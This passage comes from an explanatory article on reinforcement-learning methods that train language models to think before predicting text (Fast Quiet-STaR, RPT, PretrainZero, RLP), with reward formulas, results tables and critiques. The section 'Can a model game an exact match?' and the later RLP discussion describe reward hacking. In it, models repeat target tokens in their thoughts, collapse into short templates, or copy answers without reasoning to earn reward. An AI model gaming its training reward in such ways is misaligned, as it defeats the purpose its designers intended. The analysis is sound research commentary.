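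They argue that a short thought is harder to learn than a long one, because the model has to fit the same reasoning into less space. So they start with long thoughts and shorten them in stages:

1. The model trains with 16-token thoughts, scored on the next eight true tokens.
2. It continues from that checkpoint for 50 steps with 12-token thoughts, scored on four true tokens.
3. It trains for another 50 steps with 8-token thoughts, again scored on four.
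4. A final reinforcement learning stage trains it to predict text with no thoughts at all.

The team tested the models by direct answering on GSM8K, CommonsenseQA, PIQA (physical common sense) and SIQA (social situations). The table shows accuracy in percent for each test and the average of all four.

| Model and method | Thought tokens | Seconds to first token | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA | Average |
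|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, as released | none | 0.028 | 4.9 | 35.4 | 32.0 |
| Quiet-STaR | 16 | 0.738 | 9.8 | 45.3 | 39.2 |
| Quiet-STaR | 8 | 0.305 | 7.2 | 39.3 | 34.5 |
| Fast Quiet-STaR | 8 | 0.305 | 9.8 | 49.0 | 41.7 |
| Fast Quiet-STaR, final stage | none | 0.028 | 9.6 | 49.2 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, as released | none | 0.026 | 11.6 | 52.4 | 48.7 |
| Quiet-STaR | 16 | 0.633 | 17.7 | 66.5 | 57.5 |
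| Quiet-STaR | 8 | 0.269 | 11.9 | 54.9 | 49.3 |
| Fast Quiet-STaR | 8 | 0.269 | 16.9 | 59.3 | 53.5 |
| Fast Quiet-STaR, final stage | none | 0.026 | 16.5 | 60.3 | 54.4 |

With 8-token thoughts, staged training clearly beats ordinary Quiet-STaR on both models. It also beats the 16-token version on Mistral 7B, but not on Qwen2.5 7B, where the original method with long thoughts remains the most accurate.

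Huang and colleagues argue that longer training alone doesn't explain Fast Quiet-STaR's gains, because extra steps make ordinary Quiet-STaR worse, while their method improves within 20 to 40 steps. The order of the stages also matters. When they went from short thoughts to long ones instead of the reverse, the final 16-token model did worse than Fast Quiet-STaR with 8-token thoughts. When they skipped the intermediate stages and went straight from 16-token thoughts to none, average accuracy was 5.2 points lower.

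They also show the models' thoughts on a question about a robe that takes 2 bolts of blue fiber and half as much white. Just before the answer, the Fast Quiet-STaR model's thought is "2 + 1", the correct sum, while the ordinary 8-token model's thought is "Q: The".

### Removing the thoughts

Most surprisingly, removing the thoughts lowers Mistral 7B's average score by only 0.7 points, and Qwen2.5 7B does slightly better without them. The advantage over the released model also holds when the model writes out its working. With a majority vote over six solutions, the trained Mistral 7B without thoughts scores 52.4% on GSM8K, compared with the released model's 43.3%, and runs just as fast.

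Huang and colleagues conclude that the model has absorbed its explicit thinking into its hidden states. In the final stage, they compare two losses on each token, one from the 8-token model after a thought and one from the model that predicts directly:

reward = loss with a thought − loss without one

They then use this reward in a REINFORCE update on the probability of the token. It is hard to see how the rule as printed would teach a model to catch up with its thinking version. In the proof about odd numbers, suppose the thinking model gives the true token, 8, a probability of 0.50 (a loss of 0.69) and the direct model gives it 0.20 (a loss of 1.61). The reward is −0.92. If the update applies to the true token, as the formula suggests, this negative reward makes 8 even less likely where the direct model has most to learn. The code may well differ from the formula.

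Alternatively, much of the gain may have been there before the final stage began. Quiet-STaR's next-token loss also trains the prediction made without a thought, so a model might keep most of its improvement when its thoughts are switched off. The team found that results depended on the starting checkpoint. The 8-token Fast Quiet-STaR model gave the best results and the released Mistral 7B the worst. But they don't report how the 8-token model scores with its thoughts simply turned off, which would help separate the two explanations.

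### Where the scores stand now

Newer small models score higher without any training in silent thought. Qwen2.5 7B, as released, beats Mistral 7B trained with Quiet-STaR on both direct-answer tests, scoring 11.6% against 10.9% on GSM8K and 52.4% against 47.2% on CommonsenseQA.

The gap is wider when models can write out their working. *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (2025) reports a GSM8K score of 62.3% for the base version of Qwen2.5 with only 1.5 billion parameters, compared with 47.7% for the Quiet-STaR model with eight votes. Mathstral, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised for mathematics, scores 80% to 82% on the GSM8K questions in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*. The strongest systems of 2026 are far more capable than these small, openly released models. Answering without any working is still hard for models of this size, though, and the best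 direct-answer score on GSM8K in any Quiet-STaR experiment is 17.7%.

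## What happens when the reward is a correct guess of the next token?

In Quiet-STaR, the reward for a thought shifts as the mixing head changes. In June 2025, Dong and colleagues published *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (RPT), which has no mixing head. The model reads the start of a document, writes a thought that can run to thousands of tokens, and then makes a single guess at the next token. The reward is 1 if the guess matches the document and 0 otherwise.

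A prompt asks the model to complete a text by predicting the next token, to reason step by step, and to put its answer in a box. It also includes a reminder that a token may begin with a space. The training code then reads the contents of the last box after the thought ends.

### The prefix-matching reward

Computers store text as bytes, one for each English letter, space or punctuation mark. Let ȳ be the bytes of the guess and l their number. Let x̄ be the bytes of the document's true continuation, and let L be the set of byte counts at which a token of that continuation ends. The reward is

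r = 1 if ȳ = x̄[1:l] and l is in L, otherwise 0

where x̄[1:l] means the first l bytes of the true text.

On the magnesium page, "magnesium nitride can be" continues with " formed by heating the metal". If each word and the space before it form one token, the tokens end after 7, 10, 18, 22 and 28 bytes. In the table, a dot stands for a space.

| Guess | Bytes | Matches the start of the text? | Ends where a token ends? | Reward |
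|---|---|---|---|---|
| ·formed | 7 | yes | yes | 1 |
| ·formed·by | 10 | yes | yes | 1 |
| ·made | 5 | no | no | 0 |
| ·form | 5 | yes | no | 0 |
| formed | 6 | no (no space) | no | 0 |
| · | 1 | yes | no | 0 |

The last row shows why the rule about token endings matters. Most English words follow a space, so without the rule a model could get the reward almost everywhere by guessing a lone space.

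Comparing bytes lets the code check guesses that span several tokens or that don't exist as a single token in the vocabulary. But "formed by" gets no more reward than "formed" and can be wrong in more ways, so this reward, unlike Quiet-STaR's, gives the model no reason to predict beyond the next token. "Made" would also continue the sentence well, but it gets the same reward as nonsense.

### Three right out of eight

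RPT turns rewards into advantages with GRPO, using eight rollouts per position. Suppose three of the eight guesses are right. The mean is 3/8 = 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) = 0.484, so

right guess: (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 = +1.29
wrong guess: (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 = −0.77

*When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) gives the general form. If a share p of the rollouts is correct, each correct one gets √((1 − p)/p) and each wrong one gets −√(p/(1 − p)).

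| Right guesses out of 8 | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | no update | no update |

The training rule reinforces a correct guess most strongly when it is the only one in its group, whether the model reasoned its way to the token or got lucky, though the effect of luck should average out over many positions. From step 500 onwards, Dong and colleagues used a sampling method that replaces groups whose guesses are all right or all wrong with more informative ones.

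### Guessing the favourite

Suppose that, across all documents reaching a certain point, the next token is A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. If the model guesses A with probability g, its average reward is

0.6g + 0.4(1 − g) = 0.4 + 0.2g

This rises all the way to g = 1, so the best policy is to guess A every time.

If the model assigns probability q to A and 1 − q to B, and the reward is the log-likelihood of the token that follows, the average reward is 0.6 ln q + 0.4 ln(1 − q). Its slope, 0.6/q − 0.4/(1 − q), is zero at q = 0.6.

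| Probability the model gives A | Average right-or-wrong reward | Average log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| 0.60 | 0.52 | −0.67 |
| 0.90 | 0.58 | −0.98 |
| 0.99 | 0.60 | −1.85 |

A right-or-wrong reward trains the model to pick the most likely token, while log-likelihood also trains it to estimate how likely each token is. Pretraining normally aims for accurate probabilities, and an evaluation that only counts correct guesses, like the one for RPT, can't detect the loss of that accuracy.

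The two rewards also differ in how strongly they train the model on tokens to which it gives low probability. According to *Diversity or Precision?* (2025), if the model skips the thought and answers directly, reinforcement learning on next tokens becomes analogous to ordinary pretraining. The average right-or-wrong reward is then p, the probability the model gives the true token, and the gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p. Before GRPO's rescaling, a true token with a probability of 0.01 therefore gets a hundredth of the gradient it would get from next-token training. Eight guesses would include that token only about 8% of the time.

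Dong and colleagues tried three other rewards, which worked about as well. One checked only the first token of the guess. The other two gave partial credit for a wrong guess, equal to the probability the model had assigned to the wrong token. The model therefore got more credit for wrong guesses to which it had assigned a higher probability, regardless of how close they were to the document's text. Dong and colleagues didn't report trying log-likelihood as a reward.

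Switching to log-likelihood wouldn't guarantee calibrated probabilities either. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict yes-or-no outcomes that involve chance, using the log-likelihood of the observed outcome as the reward. In an artificial test with 20 categories of question, GRPO drove the stated probability to 0.99 wherever the true rate was above one half and to 0.01 wherever it was below. The average gap between stated probabilities and real frequencies was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division by the standard deviation.

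This happens because GRPO divides each group of rewards by that group's own spread. When most of the sampled predictions favour A, their log-likelihoods are far more spread out if B happens than if A does. Dividing by the larger spread shrinks the penalty for being too confident in A. In the 60/40 example, GRPO would push the model towards stating 99% for A. Bereket and Leskovec saw the same overconfidence when they trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict the results of gene experiments. In both tests, accuracy was nearly the same with and without the division.

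### What RPT gained

Dong and colleagues started from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already trained to write long chains of reasoning. They trained it only on the harder positions in OmniMATH, a set of 4,428 competition problems with solutions. The main run took 1,000 steps with 256 positions each, for a total of about 256,000 positions and two million rollouts. Huang and colleagues' re-run of Quiet-STaR covered a similar number of positions, but its longest thoughts were 16 tokens, while an RPT response can be up to 8,192 tokens long.

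The team tested next-token accuracy on 200 OmniMATH samples held out of training. They grouped positions by how uncertain the starting model was. As they describe the thresholds, the groups overlap, since any position uncertain enough to count as hard also meets the threshold for easy.

| Model and method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, direct prediction | 41.60% | 29.46% | 20.43% |
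| Starting model, thought first | 3.31% | 1.66% | 1.41% |
| RPT model, thought first | 45.11% | 33.56% | 23.75% |

The fair comparison is between the first row and the last. RPT correctly predicts about three more of every hundred hard tokens, but it may write thousands of tokens for each guess. The trained model roughly matches the direct predictions of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a sibling of the starting model with more than twice as many parameters.

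The middle row mostly shows that the untrained model didn't know how to do the task. A model used to answering questions has to learn what counts as a token and when to include a space. Dong and colleagues tried seven wordings of the prompt on the untrained model, and its accuracy on a single try ranged from 3.0% to 6.0%. The main experiments used the wording that scored lowest. In *LoopRPT*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) saw a similar drop with an untrained Qwen3-1.7B on OmniMATH. Its accuracy on hard tokens was 19.2% when it predicted directly and 7.4% when it reasoned first.

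RPT also improved accuracy on general reasoning tests that don't involve guessing the next token. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in 285 subjects, accuracy rose from 36.1% to 39.0%. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, it rose from 68.9% to 71.1%. Within MMLU-Pro, business questions improved more (65.5% to 72.0%) than mathematics (86.0% to 91.5%), while economics fell from 81.5% to 78.5%.

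Dong and colleagues also state that RPT beats the 32-billion-parameter model by 7 points on SuperGPQA and about 22 on MMLU-Pro, but in their results the margins are 1.8 and 14.6. The larger figures match RPT's lead over the 14-billion-parameter model when that model answers without thinking first. The 32-billion-parameter model also had to answer without thinking, and the starting model, when allowed to think, already beat it by 12 points on MMLU-Pro.

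Finally, they fitted a power law to accuracy at six points between 100 and 1,200 training steps, and it matched closely at all three levels of difficulty. They present this as evidence for a new way to scale up language models. But a curve with three adjustable parameters will usually fit six rising points well, and a twelvefold range of computation is narrow for a claim about scaling.

### The comparison model that collapsed

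The most important claim for pretraining is that RPT prepares a model better for later training. To test this, Dong and colleagues ran ordinary reinforcement learning on 256 questions with checkable answers, then tested each model on 200 others.

| Model | Before later training | After later training |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 51.2% | 52.7% |
| Starting model after next-token training on OmniMATH | 10.7% | 13.0% |
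| RPT model | 56.3% | 58.3% |

The RPT model scored 5.1 points higher than the starting model before the later training and 5.6 points higher after both had received it, so the later training added only about half a point to the lead. A lead of 5.6 points is about eleven questions out of 200. If the two models had answered different sets of 200 questions, chance alone would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time. Because they answered the same questions, chance is a less likely explanation, but the result is still far from certain.

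The middle row is much stranger, because the same text that raised one model's score by 5 points lowered R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's by 40. That model reasons at length before it answers, while OmniMATH's solutions are short and finished. Training on them directly probably taught the model to answer without reasoning first. The later training had little chance to repair the damage, because it made only 60 updates (15 passes over 256 questions in batches of 64).

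The text itself doesn't necessarily cause a collapse. In *LoopRPT*, continued next-token training on OmniMATH barely changed two small models' scores on GSM8K. One went from 78.2% to 77.6%, and the other from 81.8% to 82.4%. Those models do their extra computation in hidden states, so they may have had less of a habit of written reasoning to lose.

In *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?*, Tang, Fang and colleagues (2026) made a better comparison. They started from a base model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and gathered 152,000 long maths reasoning traces written by another model and 421,000 short human-style maths solutions from a competition website. They trained one version of the model on the traces and then used RPT on the short solutions. They trained another on a mix of both, using ordinary next-token training, so it never learned from the short solutions alone. All versions then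 went through the same reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. The table gives average accuracy on six sets of competition problems.

| Training | Before the final stage | After the final stage |
|---|---|---|
| Traces only | 48.9% | 59.0% |
| Traces, then RPT on the solutions | 50.8% | 64.2% |
| Traces and solutions mixed | 24.6% | 67.4% |

Training with RPT on the short solutions raises the score 5 points above that of the model that wasn't trained on them. Ordinary training on the mixture produces a larger gain with less than a sixtieth of the GPU time. Adding an RPT stage on top of the mixture training didn't improve the final score.

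The first column helps explain the collapse in the RPT paper. Before the final stage, the mixed model looks badly damaged because its output format is inconsistent and it sometimes skips reasoning. The final stage restores the format, and the model then overtakes the others. Dong and colleagues' damaged model might also have recovered further with more than 60 updates, although its training text contained no long traces.

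This result comes from one model with one mixing ratio, and the training text was all mathematics. Even so, it is the closest test so far of whether RPT outperforms the alternative that needs less compute, and RPT performed worse.

### Base models and raw text

Dong and colleagues acknowledge two limits of their experiments. They started from a model that could already reason, and their corpus was mostly mathematical. In pretraining, the model has usually learned only prediction, and the corpus is very broad.

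Xing, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *PretrainZero*, tried RPT's recipe under those conditions, with the base version of Qwen3-4B and text from Wikipedia. Training soon broke down because every group of rollouts was either all right or all wrong, which left nothing to learn from. Choosing positions at random instead kept training stable. They attribute the breakdown to noise in raw text. Hard tokens in a worked solution are often steps that someone could work out, but on Wikipedia they may just be arbitrary, like a birth date.

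Their own method changes the task. The model hides a span of a paragraph from itself, then reasons about what the missing words are, with the text on both sides in view. The guess earns 1 for an exact match. The choice of span earns

1 − (share of guesses that are right), or 0 if none are right

With eight guesses, the model's reward for choosing a span is 0.875 if one guess recovers it, 0.625 if three do, and 0 if all eight or none do. This pushes the model to hide spans that are difficult but possible to work out.

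| Qwen3-4B base model | MMLU-Pro | Average of six maths tests |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 51.9% | 42.5% |
| Continued pretraining on Wikipedia | 29.2% | 24.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on random spans | 55.2% | 47.9% |
| PretrainZero | 60.4% | 53.1% |

These gains counter the objection that a right-or-wrong reward works only on models that can already reason. They don't fully show that next-token guessing works, because filling a gap with text on both sides is easier and has fewer acceptable answers. The comparison model also collapsed here, losing nearly half its maths score after further training on an encyclopedia it had almost certainly seen before. That is odd for a base model, so the settings for that run may be partly responsible.

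The lead also shrank with later training. Xing and colleagues gave both the released model and the PretrainZero model 400 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning on questions. On MMLU-Pro, the released model rose to 58.8% and the PretrainZero model to 61.2%, which cut the gap from 8.4 points to 2.4. The model could therefore also have learned much of what it gained from Wikipedia through brief training on questions.

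### Can a model game an exact match?

*Reward hacking* means raising the reward in a way the designers didn't intend. Dong and colleagues argue that an exact-match rule keeps this to a minimum. They say that models tend to hack a reward like Quiet-STaR's, which measures how much a thought helps, by generating thoughts that repeat the target token. They don't report a test of this argument.

The argument is partly right. Language models tend to repeat text already in their context, so a thought that reads "8, 8, 8" makes 8 more likely to come next. Under a log-likelihood reward, repeating a correct guess can therefore earn more than writing it once, whereas an exact-match reward is 1 either way. The exact-match rule also has no learned judge that the model could exploit, and its check on token endings blocks the lone space.

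In both methods, though, the model writes its thought before it sees the true token, so it has to guess the answer and can't copy it. A thought that contains nothing but a lucky guess earns the full reward under RPT as well, because the reward depends only on whether the guess is correct.

The follow-up experiments suggest that models do take this shortcut. When Tang, Fang and colleagues trained a model with RPT, its thoughts became shorter and more alike during training, and settled into a few templates that completed the nearest phrase. After the "4." that opens a numbered step, for example, its thought was mostly about how such steps often begin with "Compute". Changing the training to keep thoughts long and varied slightly lowered the final scores on all nine benchmarks, so the templates were at least an efficient way to earn the reward.

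Xing and colleagues give an even more minimal example from training on random spans. Given a Wikipedia sentence about a racehorse that won "seventeen additional [mask] events", the model just copied the sentence with "stakes" in the gap, without any reasoning. The answer was correct, so the model received the same reward as it would have after a page of analysis.

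## What happens when the reward is a higher probability for the real text?

Under RPT's right-or-wrong scoring, a thought that makes the true token far more likely gets no reward if the model still guesses wrong. RLP (Reinforcement Learning Pre-training) rewards the increase in the true token's probability. Hatamizadeh and colleagues developed it at NVIDIA in 2025 and presented it at the ICLR conference in 2026.

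### One training step

Each step starts with 512 documents, cut off at a random token. A prompt asks the model to think briefly about what should come next and then continue the text in the same style. The model writes 16 separate thoughts for each document, each up to 2,048 tokens long. The reward for a thought c is

r(c) = log p(true next token | earlier text, c) − log p̄(true next token | earlier text)

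The first term comes from the model being trained, after it writes the thought. The second comes from a slowly updated copy of the model, which reads the same text and predicts without writing a thought. After every step, each parameter of the copy becomes 99.9% of its old value plus 0.1% of the model's current value. Hatamizadeh and colleagues call the difference between the two terms the *information-gain reward*.

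If the copy gives the true token a probability of 0.10 and a thought raises it to 0.25, the reward is

ln 0.25 − ln 0.10 = −1.39 + 2.30 = 0.92

Only the ratio matters, so going from 0.01 to 0.025 also earns 0.92.

The update changes the model's parameters only through the probabilities of the thought tokens. It treats the reward as a fixed number and includes no next-token loss on the document. The paper's introduction mentions interleaving the updates with "standard likelihood training", but the method section and the algorithm both leave this out.

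RLP needs very few rewarded tokens. In the team's shorter runs, the model processed 170 million tokens of text in 200 steps of 512 documents each. With one rewarded token per document, that gives 102,400 rewarded tokens and about 1.6 million thoughts.

### Expected reward and cross-entropy

Hatamizadeh and colleagues prove that, averaged over the tokens that could really come next, the reward for a thought equals the reduction in cross-entropy:

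average r(c) = cross-entropy without thinking − cross-entropy after thought c

This follows because the first log-likelihood averages to minus the cross-entropy after the thought, and the second averages to minus the cross-entropy without it.

Suppose documents that reach a certain point in the proof about odd numbers continue with 8 in 70% of cases and 4 in 30%, and the copy gives each a probability of 0.50. If a thought leads the model to assign 0.70 to 8 and 0.30 to 4, its reward is ln(0.70/0.50) = 0.34 when 8 follows and ln(0.30/0.50) = −0.51 when 4 follows, for an average of +0.08. If a thought leads the model to assign 0.90 to 8 and 0.10 to 4, its average reward is −0.07. This reward therefore penalises overconfidence, unlike RPT's. RLP also omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation, a step that can undo this penalty.

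The second result concerns a model that could average its predictions over all the thoughts it might write. For any true token,

average of log p(token | thought) ≤ log of the average p(token | thought)

If one thought leads to a probability of 0.25 for the real text and an equally likely one leads to 0.10, the average log-likelihood is −1.84, while the logarithm of the average probability, 0.175, is −1.74. If the copy assigns the text a probability of 0.10, the average reward is 0.46, but averaging the two predictions would give a gain of 0.56. The average reward, which RLP maximises, is therefore a *lower bound* on what the model could gain by averaging its predictions over many thoughts. The two are equal only when every thought leads to the same probability for the real text, as would happen if the model ignored its thoughts.

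On ordinary text from Wikitext-103, the loss fell from 1.77 per token for the released Qwen3-1.7B model to 1.50 after RLP. The team attributes the drop to the model's thoughts.

### The slow copy cancels out

RLP doesn't use the rewards directly. It first turns them into group-relative advantages:

A_i = G/(G − 1) · (r_i − r̄)

G is the number of thoughts for the document, 16 in the main runs, and r̄ is their average reward. That average includes each thought's own reward. The factor in front corrects for this, so A_i equals the thought's reward minus the average reward of the other 15.

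Let S_i be the log-likelihood of the true token after thought i, and let B be the slow copy's log-likelihood for the same token. Then r_i = S_i − B. The copy reads the document without any thought, so B is the same for all 16 thoughts, and the average reward is S̄ − B. The subtraction gives

r_i − r̄ = (S_i − B) − (S̄ − B) = S_i − S̄

The slow copy has dropped out. The table shows this for four thoughts and two different slow copies.

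| Probability of the true token after the thought | Reward if the copy gives it 0.10 | Reward if the copy gives it 0.40 | Advantage in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | +0.92 | −0.47 | +1.15 |
| 0.10 | 0 | −1.39 | −0.07 |
| 0.10 | 0 | −1.39 | −0.07 |
| 0.05 | −0.69 | −2.08 | −1.00 |

With the second copy, every thought makes the prediction worse than no thought, yet the model receives exactly the same update. Hatamizadeh and colleagues discuss this all-negative case and correctly argue that shifting probability towards the least harmful thought still raises the expected reward. But the same algebra undermines their claim about the slow copy.

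They argue that the copy's lag mitigates reward hacking. They say a copy that kept pace with the model would shrink the reward towards zero and "invite degenerate strategies", while a frozen one would drift too far from the model. They also say the copy prevents artificial inflation of the reward. These things can happen to the reward, but the update doesn't depend on B, so the lag can't protect training from them.

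A model could make its thoughts look more useful by getting worse at predicting without them. RLP prevents this by comparing thoughts with each other, which cancels the no-thought prediction out of the reward. The requirement that a thought help predict the real text remains, because it is part of S_i. Neither the comparison nor this requirement stops the model from repeating a likely token in a thought to make that token even more likely.

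The team's own test fits the algebra. They varied the share of its old value that the copy keeps at each step, from 0.99 to 0.9995:

| Share kept | Overall score |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 38.82 |
| 0.995 | 39.21 |
| 0.999 | 39.54 |
| 0.9995 | 39.20 |

Hatamizadeh and colleagues see a clear peak at 0.999. But if the code follows the published formula, all four runs used the same method, and the 0.7-point spread between them is due to chance.

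The code might differ from the formula in a way that makes the copy matter, for example by capping the rewards or dropping negative ones before subtracting the average, or by averaging across documents. Dividing by the standard deviation wouldn't make it matter, since subtracting the same number from every reward doesn't change their spread. The public repository of Hatamizadeh and colleagues doesn't settle this. An index record from September 2025 lists only a README and a licence, and a copy of the repository's page from that December shows no releases. On the discussion page where they presented the paper, one reader complained that the "code" consisted of a licence and a PDF, and another asked where the code was.

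Anyone reimplementing RLP from the formula could leave out the copy and save the memory a second model needs. The copy would still be useful for monitoring, because with it the average reward shows whether thinking works better than not thinking.

### How close is this to Quiet-STaR?

Quiet-STaR also scores a thought against the other thoughts at the same position. If its baseline is the average log-likelihood, its reward and RLP's advantage differ only by a factor of G/(G − 1), where G is the number of thoughts. For 16 thoughts, that factor is 1.07. RLP's reward formula subtracts the text's log-likelihood without a thought from its log-likelihood with one, a kind of reward that Zelikman and colleagues found weaker. But RLP then subtracts the group average, which turns the reward into the comparison between thoughts that they adopted.

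Like GRPO, RLP clips its updates, but the algorithm as printed makes only one update per batch of thoughts. The model's probabilities haven't changed yet when the algorithm computes that update, so the clipping has no effect. The update is therefore REINFORCE with a group baseline, averaged over the tokens of each thought.

The differences lie elsewhere:

| | Quiet-STaR | RLP |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the thoughts | After every token of a 256-token passage | Before one random token per document |
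| Length of a thought | Usually 8 to 16 tokens | Up to 2,048 tokens |
| True tokens scored | Several | One |
| Prediction scored | A blend from the mixing head | The prediction after the thought |
| Thoughts that score below average | Ignored | Made less likely |
| Next-token loss | Yes | No |

The last row may explain why RLP doesn't need a mixing head. Without one, Quiet-STaR's next-token loss probably taught the model to ignore its thoughts. RLP has no such loss, so nothing directly trains the model to ignore a bad thought.

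RLP doesn't directly train the model to make better use of a good thought. It trains the model which thoughts to write, and predictions improve beyond that only because thoughts and predictions share the same parameters. In a worked example by Hatamizadeh and colleagues, the least harmful thought becomes helpful over three updates, as its reward rises from −0.30 to −0.10 to +0.05. But they chose those rewards as inputs, and the update rule only explains why the thought becomes more common, rising from 25% to 44% of samples.

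### Gains on a small model

The main experiment trained the base version of Qwen3-1.7B with RLP on a billion tokens of general pretraining text. A comparison model continued pretraining on the same text. The table shows accuracy in percent. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Test | As released | Continued pretraining | RLP |
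|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 54.16 | 72.85 | 74.48 |
| MATH500 | 48.45 | 57.52 | 58.48 |
| MMLU | 50.08 | 41.95 | 56.14 |
| MMLU-Pro | 28.17 | 27.81 | 34.62 |
| GPQA | 25.25 | 26.26 | 28.28 |
| Overall average | 30.32 | 30.85 | 36.03 |

RLP's 5-point lead over continued pretraining on the same text comes mostly from the science and knowledge tests. Continued pretraining improved maths scores nearly as much as RLP did. On MMLU, RLP raised the score by 6 points and continued pretraining lowered it by 8. As in the RPT and PretrainZero experiments, part of the advantage comes from the comparison model getting worse.

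RLP didn't help on every benchmark. On AMC23, a set of competition maths problems, it only matched continued pretraining, at 31.25%. On GPQA, its average score over four sampled answers was 27.02%, slightly below the released model's 27.52%.

The overall figures also contain an arithmetic error, because the maths average is the sum of five scores divided by six. Dividing by five changes the three overall scores to about 31.9, 32.9 and 38.1, and RLP's lead over continued pretraining stays at about 5 points. The overall average also counts the science tests twice, once with the model's most likely answers and once with sampled ones, which favours the method that did better on science.

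In a separate run on the competition problems of OmniMATH, RLP averaged 43.35%, against 41.69% for RPT.

### Larger models and later training

The team then gave all the models the same further training, first on worked reasoning examples and then with reinforcement learning on 7,500 maths problems with checkable answers. They also tested RLP on Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, a 12-billion-parameter model that combines transformer layers with layers of another design called Mamba. They took a checkpoint trained on 19.8 trillion tokens, applied RLP to 250 million more, and compared the result with the version trained on the full 20 trillion.

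| Overall score | Without RLP | With RLP | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30.85 | 36.03 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B after further training | 39.90 | 42.51 | 2.6 |
| Nemotron 12B | 42.81 | 61.32 | 18.5 |
| Nemotron 12B after further training | 65.31 | 68.09 | 2.8 |

The Qwen3 figures without RLP are for the model that received continued pretraining.

RLP's scores keep rising with further training, and Hatamizadeh and colleagues write that its gains "compound." But its lead over the comparison models shrinks, by half for the small model and by 85% for the large one. Ordinary later training evidently teaches much of what RLP taught the 12-billion-parameter model. Both models keep a lead of 2.6 to 2.8 points, which is probably real because it is well above the 0.7-point spread between the four runs with different slow copies.

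RLP may mostly teach a general habit of working things out before answering. In the 200-step runs on Qwen3-1.7B, the source of the text made little difference. The average rose from 34.19% to 41.43% with OmniMATH and to 42.13% with ordinary web pages. When the team trained one model only on science text and another only on maths, the science model scored slightly higher on maths, 49.17% against 48.23%, though the team says the opposite in its commentary. If RLP mainly taught content, the type of text should have mattered more.

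RLP also helped a stronger model. The base version of Qwen3-14B rose from 60.66% to 65.00% after a billion tokens, though the team reports no comparison with continued pretraining for that run.

Another experiment used a much earlier Nemotron checkpoint, trained on 4 trillion tokens, a fifth of the full amount. A billion tokens of RLP doubled its overall score, from 12.05% to 24.08%. Its GSM8K score rose from 29.56% to 81.42%, but its MMLU score rose only from 11.59% to 13.10%. MMLU questions have four options, so random guessing would score 25%, and the model must often have failed to give a usable answer. The scores therefore depend partly on what the model knows and partly on whether it can finish an answer in the expected form, and the GSM8K gain probably reflects both.

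A single early checkpoint can't show when in pretraining such training should begin. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) is designed to address that question more fully. It describes pretraining a one-billion-parameter model from scratch, saving checkpoints along the way, and comparing three later training pipelines from each one. But its rewards come from maths problems with checkable answers, not from ordinary text.

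### Long thoughts, few rollouts

RLP is very sensitive to how long the thoughts can be. The released Qwen3-1.7B scored 34.03% on this version of the overall average.

| Maximum length in tokens | GSM8K | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2.84 | 11.50 |
| 256 | 13.86 | 14.08 |
| 512 | 46.58 | 24.65 |
| 1,024 | 75.13 | 38.89 |
| 2,048 | 77.12 | 42.17 |
| 4,096 | 76.50 | 42.21 |

With thoughts limited to 512 tokens or fewer, the trained model did worse than the released one, which scored 54.16% on GSM8K. Quiet-STaR improved with thoughts of 8 to 16 tokens, but its tests required an answer without written working, whereas RLP's models work through problems at length. A worked solution rarely fits into 64 tokens, so a model that has learned to stop after 64 will fail at maths even if its short thoughts help it predict web pages. Applying the limit during the tests as well would cause the same failure.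 Either way, the experiment shows that RLP needs long thoughts to score well on maths benchmarks, but not that short thoughts are useless for predicting text.

The number of thoughts per document matters much less. The overall scores with 4, 8, 16 and 32 thoughts were 41.38, 41.95, 42.17 and 41.75. Hatamizadeh and colleagues chose 16, but the scores differ by at most 0.8 points, about the same as the spread between the runs with different slow copies. Four thoughts gave 90% of the gain from 16 with a quarter of the generated text.

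### What pretraining leaves to learn

The models that made these gains were pretrained on text that may already have covered much of what the benchmarks test. When nobody knows exactly what that text contained, it is hard to tell whether reinforcement learning adds ability or only makes existing ability more reliable. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, removed that uncertainty by generating all the training text themselves.

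The researchers pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems, each with a known chain of 2 to 10 arithmetic steps. They then used GRPO to train the models on 200,000 problems from different ranges of difficulty. A solution counted as correct only if both its reasoning steps and its answer were right. They measured *pass@1*, the chance of solving a problem in one try, and *pass@128*, the chance of solving it at least once in 128 tries.

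On problems of the length covered in pretraining, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128. The model became more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. On longer problems, pass@128 rose consistently, by up to 42 points, when the training problems had 11 to 14 steps, just beyond what pretraining had covered. Problems had to be hard enough to leave room for improvement but not so hard that the model never succeeded.

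How much of the pretraining text covers a topic also matters. The same arithmetic can appear in a story about a zoo or a school. In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave the models almost all their pretraining in one setting and varied how many simple two-step problems they saw in another. When the second setting made up 0.1% of the text or less, later reinforcement learning did not carry the skill over to it. At 1%, the skill carried over even to problems with 20 steps.

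These models are tiny, and their reward came from checking their answers, so the results may not carry over directly to RLP. But they suggest that RLP's scores can't distinguish new ability from greater reliability, because the scores measure accuracy on a single attempt, which rose in both cases. Running the RLP and comparison models 128 times on each problem would be a better test.

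## Can the model be trained to predict whole sentences after thinking?

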